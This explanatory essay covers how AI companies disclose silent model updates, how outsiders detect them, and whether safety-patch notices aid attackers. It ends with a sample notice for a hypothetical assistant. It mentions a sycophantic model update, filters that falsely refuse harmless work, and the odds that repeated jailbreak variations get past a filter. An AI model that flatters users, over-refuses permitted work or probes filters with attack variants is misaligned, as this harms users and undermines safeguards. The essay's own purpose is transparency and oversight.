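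Personality changes are even less likely to qualify. Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A chatbot that encourages delusions in one person at a time doesn't meet this test, however many people it harms. Under the EU Code, a change in a model's tendencies matters only if it weakens the case for accepting the model's risks to society, which making a companion chatbot colder would rarely do.

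The Code treats new tools as a possible reason to update the Model Report. Taking a tool away or adding an approval step usually makes an agent less dangerous, so the travel agency whose agent can no longer send emails overnight probably wouldn't learn about the change through these rules. The EU's new consumer ban doesn't protect the agency either, because it is a business. Its owner has to rely on her contract and whatever the AI company chooses to publish.

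### Nine companies and seven hosts

In an August 2026 study, Abraham and Bucknall scored what nine companies choose to publish about the models they offer through their own APIs. The companies were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21. The 29 questions covered version names, changelogs, differences between the chatbot and the API, retirement, safety tests, reproducibility, and whether outsiders can monitor the service. The average score was 16.4 out of 37 points, or 44%. OpenAI scored highest with 23, and Meta lowest with 8.

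All nine companies put a version or date in their API model names, and seven published numerical results from safety tests. But none gave outsiders a way to verify that they were using the system the company had tested. For example, OpenAI's report on GPT-5 calls the tested models gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main, but doesn't connect those names to gpt-5-2025-08-07, which a developer can request. Anthropic came closest, because it identified a fixed snapshot of Opus 4.7 as the tested model. But some of its figures were the highest results from several internal versions, and outsiders couldn't check which filters the live service was using.

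None of the nine companies disclosed which snapshot ran its chatbot, and only Mistral included chatbot updates in its developer changelog. Only two specifically identified safety-related changes in their release notes. None tied its content policy to particular model versions, so a developer can't tell which policy a given snapshot was built to follow.

Abraham and Bucknall also assessed seven hosting companies against four criteria. Six met three of them, and Fireworks AI met two. A model can behave differently from one host to another. Microsoft's Azure applies content filters by default that OpenAI's own API does not, so a developer who switches to Azure may see new refusals even though no one has retrained the model. Another host, Replicate, identifies each deployed version by a code calculated from its contents. A tester who records the code can later confirm that the version is identical,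 which shows that such verification is practical.

One person did all the scoring. A co-author checked whether the evidence supported the scores but did not rescore the companies, so nobody knows how closely two raters would have agreed. The researchers looked only at public information, so a low score doesn't mean that a company tests its models badly or deceives anyone. The total is also a poor guide for chatbot subscribers, because only two of the 37 points concern the chatbot directly. A company could score 35 without revealing which version its subscribers use or when that version changes. The zeros matter more than the ranking because the researchers searched for a counterexample to each one.

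### Three triggers for disclosure

Abraham and Bucknall propose replacing vague terms such as "substantial modification" with three triggers. Each would have different consequences.

A capability trigger would require a full new safety evaluation if a model's test scores shifted beyond a set threshold, if it gained a dangerous ability, or if it refused noticeably more or fewer requests on a fixed test. A company could tune the model to do well on that test while its behavior changed elsewhere. If the test contained only harmful requests, it would also miss new refusals of harmless ones, like those in Opus 4.7.

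A drift trigger would require a company to update its documentation when answers to a large set of prompts changed by more than a chosen amount. This could have caught the sycophantic GPT-4o update if enough of the prompts invited flattery. But an overall figure can hide changes that matter a great deal to a few people. If 20 of 10,000 prompts concern self-harm and a patch changes all 20 answers, only 0.2% of the set has changed, while a harmless new greeting could change far more. Someone would therefore have to choose separate thresholds for sensitive subjects.

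A component trigger would require a company to log, within a fixed time, any change to its classifiers, system prompts, routing, tools or certain other parts. It would clearly cover Fable 5's July classifier and the travel agency's lost email access. It would also cover every trivial edit to a system prompt, so important changes could be hard to find in a long log. Outsiders can't see most of these parts, so they would have to trust the company to record every change.

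The component trigger is still the most useful for customers, because nobody has to predict which behaviour will change. A company could make its log easier to read by marking the entries that added refusals or removed permissions. Drift tests could help outsiders find changes that the company failed to log.

### How outsiders detect a silent update

In 2023, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou first released *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing Over Time?*, an early and influential attempt to track these changes. They gave the same tasks to the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The June version of GPT-4 was less willing to answer sensitive questions. Its code was also less likely to run when the researchers used its answers unedited, partly because it put formatting marks around the code. A person could ignore those marks, but they would break a program that ran the answers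 automatically.

The researchers could make this comparison because OpenAI still offered both snapshots to developers. Someone who tests the ChatGPT app usually has only the answers she saved before a change. She also has to repeat each question, because even an unchanged model can answer differently each time.

Newer methods are better at detecting small changes. In *Model Equality Testing* (2025), Gao, Liang and Guestrin compare many answers from an API with answers from a trusted copy of the same model. If the two sets differ more than chance would explain, the API is probably serving something else. This works well for models whose weights anyone can download, but outsiders have no trusted copy of Claude or GPT-6.

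Chauvin and colleagues' hourly test with the letter "x" avoids this problem by comparing an API with its own past, but it needs the probabilities behind each answer, which many services don't provide. Their 2026 method for detecting changes with few tokens uses only the answers to prompts for which two next tokens are almost equally likely. Suppose a model completes a sentence with "red" about as often as "blue". Even slight retraining may make it choose "red" nearly every time, so a few short answers can reveal a change that would hardly affect ordinary prompts.

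These methods show that something changed, but not what or why, and they can miss a new safety classifier. To detect new refusals, a tester needs many harmless requests that resemble what the classifier is meant to block. If false refusals rise from 4% to 6%, the tester will see about two more refusals in 100 requests, which could easily happen by chance, and about 20 more in 1,000, which is much less likely to happen by chance.

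Testers may also need the company's permission. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine companies had terms that either restricted benchmarking or banned competing uses broadly enough to discourage it. In July 2025, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude under such a clause, and journalists reported that benchmarking was among Anthropic's concerns. The researchers propose legal protection for people who test models in good faith in the public interest. Such protection seems necessary if regulators expect outsiders to find updates that companies don't announce.

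### Would a notice help attackers?

Companies can object that describing a safety patch helps attackers find weaknesses. If Anthropic had published the Amazon researchers' technique in full, people could have tried variations of it on Fable 5 and used the original against other companies' models.

Software companies have dealt with this problem for decades. A researcher who finds a security hole normally reports it privately to the maker and agrees to wait, often for 90 days, before publishing the details. The delay gives the maker time to write a patch and customers time to install it. Publication then lets others learn from the mistake, and the deadline discourages the maker from ignoring the report.

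The case for delaying disclosure is weaker in one respect for a chatbot, because the company can patch its own service for everyone at once. But other hosts may run the same model and need more time to add the filter. Nobody can patch every downloaded copy of an open-weight model, and the same attack may work on competitors' models too. A filter also rarely blocks every variation of an attack. If each variation has an independent 1% chance of getting past it, someone who tries 100 of them has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

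These are good reasons to delay publishing the technique and the filter's exact rules, but not to hide that the filter exists or how it affects ordinary work. An attacker finds out that the filter exists as soon as it blocks her, and she has more reason than most customers to keep probing it. A notice such as "Debugging network programs may now trigger a block" would give her little information she couldn't get in a few minutes, but it could save a developer days of looking for a fault in his own code. Anthropic disclosed about this much when it brought Fable 5 back.

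SB 53 is a reasonable model for what to hold back. Under it, a developer may remove details from its published documents to protect public safety or cybersecurity, among other reasons. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years. Customers then at least know that something is missing, and a regulator can later check whether the company had a good reason.

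### A notice for one patch

Suppose a company sells a coding assistant called Larch. Researchers have found a way to make it help with break-ins, and on January 11, 2027 the company adds a filter. It could email its customers this notice the same day:

> Since 09:00 UTC today, a new filter has been checking requests to Larch about computer security, both in the app and in the API. We added it because researchers found a way around our safeguards. We have not retrained the model. The filter also blocks some harmless work, mostly debugging of network programs. In our tests, it blocked 3 of every 100 harmless coding requests that worked yesterday. A smaller model will answer blocked requests, and you will see a label when it does. If we block something by mistake, you can press "Report" under the answer. If you are a consumer in the EU and the filter causes you more than minor difficulty, you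 can cancel until February 10 and get a refund for the time you have left. For developers, the filter applies to larch-2 and all dated snapshots, and blocked requests return the code "safety_fallback". The changelog has 200 harmless requests that you can use to test your own product. On February 10 we will report how much harmless work the filter has actually blocked. We are not yet publishing the researchers' method, because it may work on other companies' models, but we plan to describe it by April 11.

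The company would send regulators the method and the full test results in confidence on January 11, and warn other developers whose models might be vulnerable. Customers can wait for the method because they don't need it to decide whether to keep using Larch. They also have to wait for the actual rate of mistaken blocks, which the company can't know on the first day. If the rate was 8 in 100 instead of 3, the company should give the new figure in its February report and explain how it will narrow the filter. If other developers' models were still vulnerable in April, the company could postpone describing the method, but it should tell its customers why and set a new date.
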